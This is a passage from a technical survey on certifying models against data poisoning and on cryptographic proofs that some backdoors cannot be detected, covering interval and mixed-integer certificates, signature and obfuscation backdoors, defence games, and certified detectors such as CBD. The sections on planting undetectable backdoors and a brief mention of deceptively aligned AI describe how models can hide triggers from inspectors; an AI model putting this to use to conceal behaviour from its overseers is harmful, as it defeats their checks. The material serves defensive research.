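Suppose a model has one weight θ and learns the average of 100 numbers by gradient descent. The gradient is $\theta-\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the average, so with a step size of 0.1 the update is

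$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-0.1(\theta-\bar y).$$

An attacker who can change five of the numbers by up to 1 can move the average by up to 0.05 in either direction. The range of values θ can reach never becomes wider than 0.1, however long training lasts.

Interval arithmetic overestimates the range of possible weights. It calculates an upper bound on the new weight by subtracting the lowest possible gradient from the highest current weight. But the gradient is lowest when θ is lowest, and θ can't be at both ends of its interval at once. If the interval has width *w* before a step, the calculated width afterwards is 1.1*w* + 0.01, whereas the true width is 0.9*w* + 0.01.

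| Training steps | True width | Calculated width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.159 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.573 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 11.6 |

The calculated interval always contains the true one, so the certificate remains valid. After 50 steps, though, it is too wide to be useful.

The bounds are even looser for real networks. For each weight, AGT picks the *n* poisoned examples that would move that weight furthest, even though the attacker has to use the same examples for every weight. It also allows *n* poisoned examples in every batch. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required large batches or only a few passes through the data. They also got weaker guarantees with the error function normally used for classification with more than two classes.

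### What AGT certified

The method works best when the attacker can make only small changes. Sosnin and colleagues trained a small network to predict household electricity use and obtained a meaningful bound on its error even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in a batch. A partition vote can't cover such an attack, because every base model would count as compromised.

One backdoor experiment used OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans, and a network that separates normal scans from abnormal ones. The network was pretrained without scans showing drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, and then only its last layer was retrained with those scans included. Each retraining batch contained 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen. When the attacker could only change labels, it took at least 600 false labels per batch to bring certified accuracy down to the accuracy of the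 pretrained network.

The backdoor results were much weaker. Even with no poison, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.009 at test time pushed certified accuracy below 50%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is just over two steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Most of the difficulty in that test came from the trigger, so a better analysis of training alone would not have helped much.

On MNIST with false labels, DPA had higher certified accuracy than AGT at every attack size tested. AGT produced its certificates in seconds, whereas DPA's 3,000 models took about 20 hours to train. AGT could certify some predictions that an earlier smoothing method could not, but only with few false labels.

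Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz developed a similar joint method called FullCert in 2024. Sosnin and colleagues say it covers small changes to every training example but not arbitrary replacement of a few.

### Solving the training process exactly

Intervals lose track of how the weights depend on one another. A mixed-integer program keeps these relationships. It is an optimisation problem in which some variables can take any value and others must be whole numbers. For each training example, a variable $s_i$ is 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 otherwise, with the condition

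$$\sum_i s_i\leq n.$$

Other equations describe each gradient and each weight update. A solver then searches for the combination that moves a weight furthest.

Sosnin and colleagues compared the two approaches on 128 points in two dimensions, using a model with ten weights and an attacker who could flip one label. Interval arithmetic took 2.2 seconds and produced ten intervals whose widths added up to 339.7. A mixed-integer program for the whole training run took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.3. To check the results, they retrained the model with each label flipped in turn, and every endpoint of the mixed-integer program's intervals matched a real attack.

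Even exact intervals lose some information, because they allow combinations of weights that no single attack could produce. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, remove this last gap by putting the attack, the training and the test predictions into one problem. While the solver runs, it produces two numbers:

- the damage done by the best attack found so far, which is a lower bound on the worst case;
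- a limit on the damage that any allowed attack could do, which is an upper bound.

When the lower and upper bounds are equal, the developer knows the worst attack and has an exact certificate. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

The models in these experiments had a single linear layer, and each run had a time limit of one hour:

| Dataset | Training examples | Input features | Attack studied |
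|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | 4 | Replacing 8 examples with anything in a fixed range |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 9 | Flipping labels |
| Diabetes | 320 | 10 | Changing 50 target values by a limited amount |

On Halfmoons, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped at most five labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. The solver can rule out many of these combinations without trying them, but the problem still grows quickly. The solver also needs a separate variable for every weight at each training step, so a network with a million weights trained for 1,000 steps would need a billion variables for the weights alone.

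Earlier methods based on intervals or partial optimisation certified 0% accuracy on all of these small problems. The exact method shows that their failure to certify a model doesn't necessarily mean it is vulnerable. On Diabetes, the solver also found an attack that made the training error swing up and down instead of settling, which could help researchers design stronger attacks.

Sosnin and colleagues explain how to obtain a joint certificate by also letting the attacker change the test inputs, but their experiments certify robustness only against attacks on the training data.

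### Nearest neighbours

Some learners are simple enough to certify without following a training process. In a nearest-neighbour vote, an attacker who alters *r* training examples can change at most *r* of the neighbours.

Suppose 1,000 neighbours vote, with 701 for "cat", 250 for "dog" and the rest for other labels. An attacker who alters 225 examples can at most reduce "cat" to 476 votes and raise "dog" to 475, so "cat" still wins. With the same vote counts, a partition vote would guarantee the result against only 112 altered examples, because each one can change two parts.

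This certificate covers only changes to the training data. A trigger changes the input's distance from every training example, so it could replace all 1,000 neighbours at once. A joint certificate would also have to show that no allowed trigger can bring in too many neighbours with other labels. Jia, Liu, Cao and Gong published a 2021 paper on a nearest-neighbour certificate with backdoor attacks in its title, but Saxena and colleagues list the certificate among those that don't cover joint changes.

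A developer can compare images by the features a trained network detects rather than by their raw pixels, but the proof then assumes that the attacker has not tampered with that network.

### Graph networks and the neural tangent kernel

A graph network classifies linked items, such as research papers connected by citations. Its training is as hard to analyse as that of any other network. But as a network's layers become wider, gradient descent changes each weight less, and the trained network behaves more like a simpler model based on a fixed measure of similarity between examples, called the neural tangent kernel.

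With squared error and labels of +1 and −1, the simpler model's score for an input *x* is

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of the *i*-th training example and $a_i(x)$ is a weight that depends on the similarities but not on the labels. The sign of the score gives the prediction. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so the worst attack flips the labels that contribute most to the current answer.

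For example, suppose the score is 0.50 and the three largest contributions are 0.12, 0.09 and 0.06. Flipping the first two labels lowers the score by 0.42, to 0.08, and the prediction stays the same. Flipping the third as well lowers the score to −0.04 and changes the prediction. The exact certified radius is therefore two false labels. Other error functions need a harder calculation, but the similarities stay fixed when only labels change.

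Sosnin and colleagues describe a certificate of this type for graph networks. It covers only false labels, so it is a training-only certificate and can't rule out a trigger in the features. It is exact for an infinitely wide network. Real networks have finite width, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to the network in use unless the developer can also bound the difference between the two.

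## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

A certificate against poisoning depends on a training algorithm that the developer runs, whether it takes a vote, adds noise or clips gradients. Someone who receives a finished model can only look for signs of a backdoor. Attackers have beaten many published detectors, though this doesn't rule out a better one. For some backdoors, however, cryptographic proofs show that any detector that found them in a reasonable time would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe nobody can solve efficiently.

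### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares an honest trainer, who runs an agreed algorithm, with an attacker, who runs a different one that returns a model and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can make a small change to an input so that the model classifies it differently. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company could then sell customers advice on changing the last digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan.

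The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which trainer produced a model. Let *Q* be a detector that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, *h* an honest model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The requirement is that, for every efficient *Q*,

$$\left|\Pr[Q(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[Q(h)=1]\right|\leq \text{negl}(n).$$

Here *n* is a security parameter, such as the length of the key. "Efficient" means the detector's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³. "Negl" is a negligible amount, which eventually falls below 1/*n*<sup>k</sup> for every *k*. An efficient detector that flags 5% of honest models will therefore also flag about 5% of backdoored ones. The statement covers only what happens as *n* grows, so it doesn't determine how long a key must be in practice.

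Whether a backdoor can be detected also depends on the detector's access to the model. A black-box detector can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while a white-box detector also has the architecture and every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger, since anyone with the weights can also run any query.

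### A backdoor that no query can reveal

The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works for any model, and they introduce it with a simple checksum. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into *n* groups and picks a secret string of *n* bits, one for each group. The backdoor activates if the parity (odd or even) of the count of non-negative numbers in every group matches that group's secret bit. A given input passes by accident with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup> for *n* = 128. But the attacker can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group.

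Anyone who reads the model, or sees enough triggered inputs, can work out the checksum's secret string. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature. The attacker creates a secret signing key and a public verification key. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature belongs to a message, but producing a valid signature requires the secret key.

The backdoored model reads its input as three parts: a message *w*, one bit *y* for the answer the attacker wants, and a space σ for a signature. With labels +1 and −1, it computes

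$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker uses the backdoor by signing (*w*, *y*) and writing the signature into σ. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. The backdoored model therefore passes every accuracy test that the original passes, however large the test set. Seeing existing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, because each signature fits only one message. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

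The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls this the minimal cryptographic assumption. If it is false, digital signatures in general are insecure.

The trigger can be very small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. An attacker could store a 512-bit signature and the bit *y* in the last binary digits of 513 of these numbers. Each would change by at most 1, which nobody would see. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance would be at most √513/255, or about 0.09. Changing one bit of the signature makes it invalid, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can use error-correcting codes to make it withstand some noise.

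The construction is much weaker against someone who can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector may find the part of the network that checks signatures. The inspector would then know about the backdoor but still couldn't trigger it. They show that a suitable signature check fits into four layers, so it adds no depth to a network that already has four or more, but they don't prove that this hides the check.

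*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) builds a signature backdoor for image classifiers, in which the signature check runs alongside the original network. It reports that decoding the trigger adds considerable overhead and that its applications strictly require black-box access. Users have this kind of access when a company offers its model only through an online service.

### Surviving further training

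Goldwasser and colleagues show how an attacker can prevent a user from removing the backdoor by fine-tuning the model. The attacker makes three copies of the network and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing any one weight affects at most one copy, so the majority vote stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, whatever error the user tries to reduce, and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

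The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, and the resulting network can't learn anything new. A user might notice this, because fine-tuning the network for a different task brings no improvement. A more practical attack would let the rest of the network learn and protect only the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the check is often protected anyway, because it stays inactive on every input the user can find and so receives no gradient.

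### A backdoor hidden in random weights

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a narrower type of model called random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$. The classifier is

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right),$$

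where each $g_i$ is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers and each $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

The attacker picks a secret vector *s* and draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, so that $g_i\cdot s$ is always very close to half an odd number, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 2.5. The rest of the training is honest. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds *s* to the input. If $g_i\cdot s=(2k+1)/2$, then

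$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot(x+s)+b_i)\big)=\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)+(2k+1)\pi\big)=-\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big).$$

The trigger changes the sign of every hidden unit's contribution, so the score changes sign too. For example, if three units contribute 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.5. After the trigger, they contribute −0.6, 0.2 and −0.1, and the score is −0.5.

The weight vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of *s*, called Gaussian pancakes, and look like ordinary Gaussian noise in every other direction. A detector given *s* can find the layers easily, but without *s* it would have to find one direction in a space with many dimensions. Spectral methods don't help, because if they did, they would also distinguish the pancakes from plain noise, which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 to be as hard as certain lattice problems.

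Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two lattice problems is hard even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve approximating its shortest vectors or their length. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers rests on similar assumptions. They also give a version of their backdoor for networks with one random layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Its proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables, is hard.

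In both versions the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. A customer could demand proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data and still receive a backdoored model. To guard against this, the customer would have to supply the random numbers or check where they came from.

### How far the white-box result reaches

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies two limits of the proof, which requires weights from a known random distribution so that "an honest model" has a precise meaning, and covers only networks with one hidden layer. In a deep network, the trigger's signal would have to pass through many layers that depend on one another. Training also normally adjusts every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights would survive training.

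The backdoor is also easy to copy. Anyone who has one input and its triggered version can subtract the first from the second to get *s*, then add *s* to any other input.

The size of the trigger is another weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues call it small because its length grows much more slowly than the square root of the number of input features. But if the trigger changes *k* features, its length in their proof is 2√*k*, which is at least 2. The formula for the hidden units implies that a random change of length *r* leaves a correlation of only $e^{-2\pi^2r^2}$ between a unit's old and new outputs, which is below 1% at a length of 0.5. A random change as long as the trigger would therefore change an honestly trained network's answer about half the time. The backdoor makes the change certain and lets the attacker control it, but the honestly trained network was not robust at that distance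 either.

The result also limits certificates against evasion attacks. Suppose an efficient tool inspects a finished model and certifies that no change to *x* up to a given size can alter the model's output. If the attacker's trigger is within that size, the tool must not certify the backdoored model. But if the tool can't distinguish backdoored models from honest ones, it will also fail to certify almost every honest model. This argument applies to any training algorithm that has an undetectable backdoor, even one designed to produce robust models. It doesn't rule out certificates for changes smaller than the trigger.

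### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks by changing the honest training procedure. In this setting, an honest company trains a network, converts it to a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back to a network. The company has a legitimate reason to obfuscate, because readable weights can reveal its methods and parts of its training data.

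They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart.

The attacker also needs a pseudorandom generator *G*, which stretches a seed of λ random bits into 2λ bits that look random. The backdoored circuit contains a string *R*. The backdoor opens only if the least significant bits of the input contain a seed *z* with *G*(*z*) = *R*, together with a valid signature. The proof compares three circuits:

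1. The honest circuit has no backdoor.
2. The second circuit has the backdoor code, but *R* is truly random. Since *G* can produce at most 2<sup>λ</sup> of the 2<sup>2λ</sup> possible strings, the chance that any seed fits is at most 2<sup>−λ</sup>. If none fits, the backdoor can never open, and the circuit computes the same function as the honest one. Once both have the same size, obfuscation makes them indistinguishable.
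3. In the third circuit, the attacker picks a secret seed and sets *R* to the output of *G*. The backdoor now works. But no efficient algorithm can tell this *R* from a random one, so the third circuit looks like the second.

The working backdoor therefore looks like no backdoor at all. The signature also makes it non-replicable.

Goldwasser and colleagues had doubted that indistinguishability obfuscation was strong enough for white-box undetectability in natural training procedures. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by obfuscating the honest models too. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an ordinary network, and it doesn't cover users who refuse obfuscated models. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Researchers can build indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions, but *Undetectable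 Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls it still impractical.

| Construction | Models covered | What the detector can see | Assumption | Can an observer copy the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist | No |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of random weights | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | Yes |
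| Obfuscated network (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any network, if honest models are also obfuscated | Weights and architecture | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No |

Two papers from 2026 study more ordinary networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* applies the sparse PCA approach to pretrained classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also studies pretrained image classifiers. It adds that an earlier backdoor for language models is not white-box undetectable, even though no efficient user can trigger it with full access to the weights. A detector might recognise that something is hidden without being able to trigger it.

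*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* studies a stronger property, in which the honest and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution. Even a detector with unlimited computing power would then fail, so the proof needs no cryptographic assumption about its speed. All such results still depend on which distribution of models counts as honest, which is harder to specify for a pretrained network than for a layer of Gaussian weights.

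### Detecting the trigger when it is used

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor, as long as they can recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this task into a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a class of functions *F*.
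2. A trigger *x*\* is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*. It must differ from *f* on *x*\*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The attacker knows the defender's method and can change the model in any way that stays within *F*. The defender sees the complete function but has no clean copy to compare it with.

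The random trigger is essential. Suppose *F* contains the functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker knew the trigger *x*\* in advance, they could choose an original that outputs 1 on *x*\* and a backdoored function that outputs 1 on some other input. In both cases, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, so they could only guess. This strategy fails when the attacker has to choose *f* before learning the trigger.

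### What an unlimited defender can do

If computing time doesn't matter, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of *F*. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in *F* can produce every possible pattern of labels. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(*F*).

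The winning strategy resembles a partition vote. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs and labels them with the received function. With probability at least 80%, *f* and *f*\* agree on all of these inputs. The defender learns a new function from this sample and uses it to label the suspicious input. After repeating this with fresh samples, the defender rejects the input if most of the predicted labels differ from the received function's label. Christiano and colleagues adapted the proof from work by Hanneke and colleagues, who had built on Levine and Feizi's voting method.

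For example, take a class with VC dimension 10 and an attacker who can change the answer on one input in 100,000. Each sample contains about 20,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the proof gives the defender a 99.85% chance of winning. If the VC dimension is 100,000, the attacker can win. They choose 100,000 inputs on which every pattern of labels is possible, make them equally likely and change the label of one. The new pattern is as normal for the class as the old one, so the defender has no evidence of the change.

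Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions, so the theorem helps only against very rare triggers. A bigger obstacle is that the learning method in the proof takes exponential time.

### What an efficient defender can do

If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm in the same strategy. Christiano and colleagues therefore conclude that any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. At least some artificial classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, because a defender can sometimes recognise a trigger without being able to learn the function.

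For decision trees, defence can be faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2<sup>−k</sup> of them reach a given leaf at depth *k*. The defender rejects any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects inputs that go deeper than 20. A random input goes deeper than 20 in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2<sup>21</sup>, or about 0.05%. Let the trigger reach a leaf at depth *a* in the original tree and one at depth *b* in the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and these make up at least 2<sup>−(a+b)</sup> of all inputs. If the attacker may change at most 2<sup>−41</sup> of the answers, *a* + *b* must be at least 41. Since *a* is almost never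 above 20, *b* is almost always at least 21, so the defender almost always rejects the trigger.

Efficient defence is impossible for general circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker's original model is an obfuscated function that uses a secret key *K* to give each input a bit that looks random. When the attacker learns the trigger *x*\*, they alter the key so that it still works for every other input but reveals nothing about the bit for *x*\*. The backdoored model contains the altered key and the wrong bit for *x*\*.

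If the attacker stored the correct bit instead, the model would compute the same function as the original, and obfuscation would hide the change. An efficient defender without *K* cannot tell the correct bit from the wrong one, so it can do at most negligibly better than guessing. A defender with unlimited computing power would win this game almost every time, because the backdoor affects only one input out of 2<sup>n</sup>.

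This impossibility result concerns functions built to be unreadable. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such functions, though trained networks may be hard to read in a looser sense. They don't know whether efficient defence is possible for circuits with few layers, which are also hard to learn. Their positive results assume a random trigger, but most real attackers choose their own. The assumption also doesn't fit deceptive alignment, the problem that motivated their work. A deceptively aligned AI system behaves well only when it detects that it is in training, so the trigger for its misbehaviour isn't chosen at random.

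### Poison that looks like an ordinary feature

Detection can also be impossible however much computing power the defender has. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature.

A dataset might contain 200 photographs of dogs playing with tennis balls. The dogs' owners may have taken many such photographs, or an attacker may have added all 200, correctly labelled, so that the model would call anything next to a tennis ball a dog. The files could be identical in both cases, so a detector that sees only the dataset must give the same answer in both and will be wrong in one.

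Every detector therefore needs an extra assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues build one on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much each additional example with the feature affects the model's answers on other examples that have it. An attacker could make the trigger weaker than some natural feature, but this would make the backdoor less reliable. The argument does not establish which assumptions real datasets satisfy.

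Manoj and Blum, in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021), study when a class of models can contain a backdoor. They define memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of abnormal inputs that models in the class can label in any way while still labelling normal data correctly. If this capacity is zero, a model that is correct on normal data cannot also contain a backdoor.

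For example, the corner pixel in the BadNets experiment is always dark in normal images, so a linear classifier can give it any weight without changing its output on those images. When the pixel is bright, a large positive weight produces one label and a large negative weight produces the other, so the capacity is at least one. If normal images instead filled the whole space of possible inputs, only one linear decision boundary could classify them all correctly, and the capacity would be zero.

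Large networks usually have plenty of spare capacity, but nobody has a practical way to calculate it for a modern network. Positive capacity also shows only that the class contains a backdoored model, not that a particular training method would find it from a few poisoned examples.

Pichler and colleagues treat detection as a statistical test in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024). Suppose the evidence available to the detector has distribution *P* without a backdoor and *Q* with one. A standard result says that any test satisfies

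$$\text{false alarm rate}+\text{miss rate}\ \geq\ 1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. If the distance is 0.1 and the detector raises false alarms 5% of the time, it must miss at least 85% of backdoors.

A detector that knows both distributions can at least choose the best test. Pichler and colleagues prove that universal detection, which uses no knowledge of the attacker, is impossible unless the number of possible data values is very small. They stress that detection can still work in specific settings. Their theorem doesn't show how much a detector must know about the attacker, or whether a real defender could know that much.

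### Why control of training changes the problem

A developer who trains with a partition vote doesn't need to know whether someone planted the 200 tennis ball photographs. If the certified radius for a new image is at least 200, the vote would have given the same answer without them.

The cryptographic constructions require the attacker to choose the weights, the random numbers or the final program. A developer who does the training can control all three. The random numbers need particular care because some certified methods fix their random seeds in advance. If an attacker supplied the seeds, a training-only certificate could still be valid, but the two models it compares would contain the same backdoor. A joint certificate that covers the trigger would fail, since the trigger would change the answer even with clean data.

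A defender who knows about the training process can also sometimes detect an otherwise undetectable backdoor. Christiano and colleagues note that, in the construction that defeats every efficient defender, someone who had the original key *K* could easily recognise the trigger by computing the correct bit for the suspicious input and comparing it with the model's answer.

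## What can be guaranteed about a model supplied by someone else

Someone who downloads a finished model can't split or add noise to its training data, but they can still look for one of three guarantees: a detector that always catches certain backdoors, a proof that the model has no backdoor of a given kind, or a way of using the model that makes any backdoor harmless. Because some backdoors are provably undetectable, each guarantee requires an assumption about the trigger or the task.

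### An alarm based on noise

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes a certified backdoor detector for a user who has the model and a small set of clean, labelled images. The attacker may control the whole training process but plants only one trigger with one target class.

CBD relies on the trigger surviving noise. An attacker usually wants a backdoor to work even if the camera is a little blurry, so most images close to a triggered image should also get the attacker's label. If the trigger is small, the original clean image is close to the triggered one, so some noisy copies of the clean image will also get the attacker's label.

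To measure this, the user picks one image from each of the *K* classes and makes many noisy copies of each (1,024 in the experiments). Let $p_k(c)$ be the share of noisy copies of the *k*-th image that the model assigns to class *c*. The local dominant probability is

$$s=\max_c\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(c).$$

Suppose there are four classes. If every noisy copy keeps its original label, each class gets a quarter of the labels and *s* is 0.25. If a backdoor moves 40% of the noisy copies from each of the first three classes into the fourth, the fourth class's average share is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4, so *s* is 0.55.

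The user also needs to know which values of *s* are normal. They have no accurate clean model to compare with, so they train rough "shadow models" on their small clean dataset and calculate *s* for each. CBD then uses conformal prediction to set a threshold from the ranking of these scores. With 100 shadow models and a significance level of 5%, CBD flags the suspect model if it scores higher than at least 95 of them.

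Badly trained shadow models sometimes have very high scores, which makes the threshold too high. The user can discard the highest scores as outliers. If the user discards 20 of the 100, the suspect model only has to score higher than 76 shadow models to set off the alarm.

Discarding scores weakens the guarantee against false alarms. With many shadow models and no discarded scores, the proof limits the false alarm rate to about 5%. If the user discards a fifth of the scores, the limit rises to 24%. The proof also assumes that shadow models tend to score higher than properly trained clean models, which Xiang and colleagues found on their four datasets.

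### Which backdoors must set off the alarm

Let τ be the threshold, σ the standard deviation of the noise and Δ the largest ℓ<sub>2</sub> size of the trigger on the chosen images. Let π be the trigger's robustness, meaning the share of noisy copies of a triggered image that still get the attacker's label, for whichever chosen image has the lowest share. CBD is guaranteed to detect the backdoor if

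$$\Delta<\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(\pi)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the normal quantile. The proof uses the same bound as randomised smoothing, but in the opposite direction. It starts from the triggered image, where the attacker's label is common, and shows that the label must still be fairly common around the clean image.

If σ is 1 and τ is 0.4, CBD is guaranteed to detect any trigger smaller than 1.90 that still produces its target label in 95% of noisy copies. The size limit falls to 0.51 if the trigger produces that label in only 60% of copies, and there is no guarantee below 40%.

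Xiang and colleagues tested this on 50 backdoored models per dataset, each with a random trigger of ℓ<sub>2</sub> size at most 0.75 and an attack success rate of at least 90%. They knew the triggers, so they could check which attacks met the condition.

| Dataset | Guaranteed to be detected | Detected | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
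| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

These are the best results over a range of noise levels and outlier settings, so a user who has to choose the settings in advance may do worse. They also aren't comparable with certified accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, who designed PECAN, point out that CBD has the easier task because it only has to decide whether a model has a backdoor, while PECAN has to train a classifier on possibly poisoned data and certify each prediction.

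### How an attacker can avoid the guarantee

The user can't check the condition, because it depends on a trigger they have never seen. If there is no alarm, they can conclude only that the model has no backdoor that meets the condition. The attacker can also read the condition and choose a trigger that doesn't meet it.

An attacker could use a larger trigger. Xiang and colleagues also tested a BadNets-style square, using the shadow models to choose the noise level, as a real user would. When they discarded a fifth of the scores, the guarantee covered 15% of these attacks on traffic signs, 65% on house numbers and 25% on CIFAR-10. CBD still detected between 75% and 95% of the attacks, but the guarantee did not cover many of those detections.

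The attacker can also make the trigger fragile. CBD neither detects nor certifies WaNet, the attack that slightly warps each image. Xiang and colleagues reply that such triggers rarely survive noise in practice. When they took a majority vote over 1,024 noisy copies of each input, WaNet's success rate dropped quickly, with little loss of clean accuracy. But the user has to do this for every input, and an attacker who sends digital files directly to an unprotected model doesn't need a trigger that survives noise.

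Xiang and colleagues hope that certified detection and certified training will one day together cover all attacks, with detection catching strong backdoors and training preventing weak ones from forming. That would help developers who train their own models. A user who receives a finished model has only detection, and a large, robust trigger can fall outside its guarantee even if the user adds noise to every input.

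### Proving that no shared trigger exists

Another approach is to search through every possible trigger of a given kind. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) does this for patches of a fixed size that have the same pattern and position on every image. Like Neural Cleanse, the method checks each target label in turn, but it can also prove that no such patch exists.

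Proving that a model has no trigger is easier if the same trigger has to work on every image. Suppose the trigger is one pixel with a brightness between 0 and 1. It fools the model on one image only if the brightness is above 0.7, and on another only if it is below 0.4. An evasion certificate would fail for both images, since each has a pixel value that changes its label. But no single value works on both, so this pixel can't be a trigger that always works.

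For a 3 × 3 patch on an MNIST digit, the method has four steps:

1. The user chooses a target label and a random set of images.
2. For one position of the patch, the user lets its nine pixels take any value and calculates bounds on the output of every unit in the network. For each image, these bounds give a condition that the patch must meet to produce the target label.
3. A solver searches for a patch that meets the conditions for all the images. If there is none, no patch in that position works on the whole set.
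4. The user repeats this for all 676 positions.

The bounds are wider than the network's true range, so the solver may find a patch that doesn't work. The method then searches for a real trigger by optimisation. If it finds none, it returns "unknown". Verification is therefore compatible with the undetectability proofs, because a verifier doesn't have to reach a conclusion about every model.

A real backdoor may fail on some images, so the user also needs to rule out triggers that work most of the time. Suppose a trigger works on 90% of images. It works on all five images in a random set with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so at most 41% of such sets can be safe, meaning that no trigger works on all five images. If the user verifies many random sets and clearly more than 41% are safe, the user can conclude that no trigger has a success rate of 90% or more. For one small network and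 target label, Pham and Sun reached this conclusion after 95 sets, with a permitted error of 1%. That is the smallest number their test allows, so all 95 sets must have been safe.

### How large a network can be

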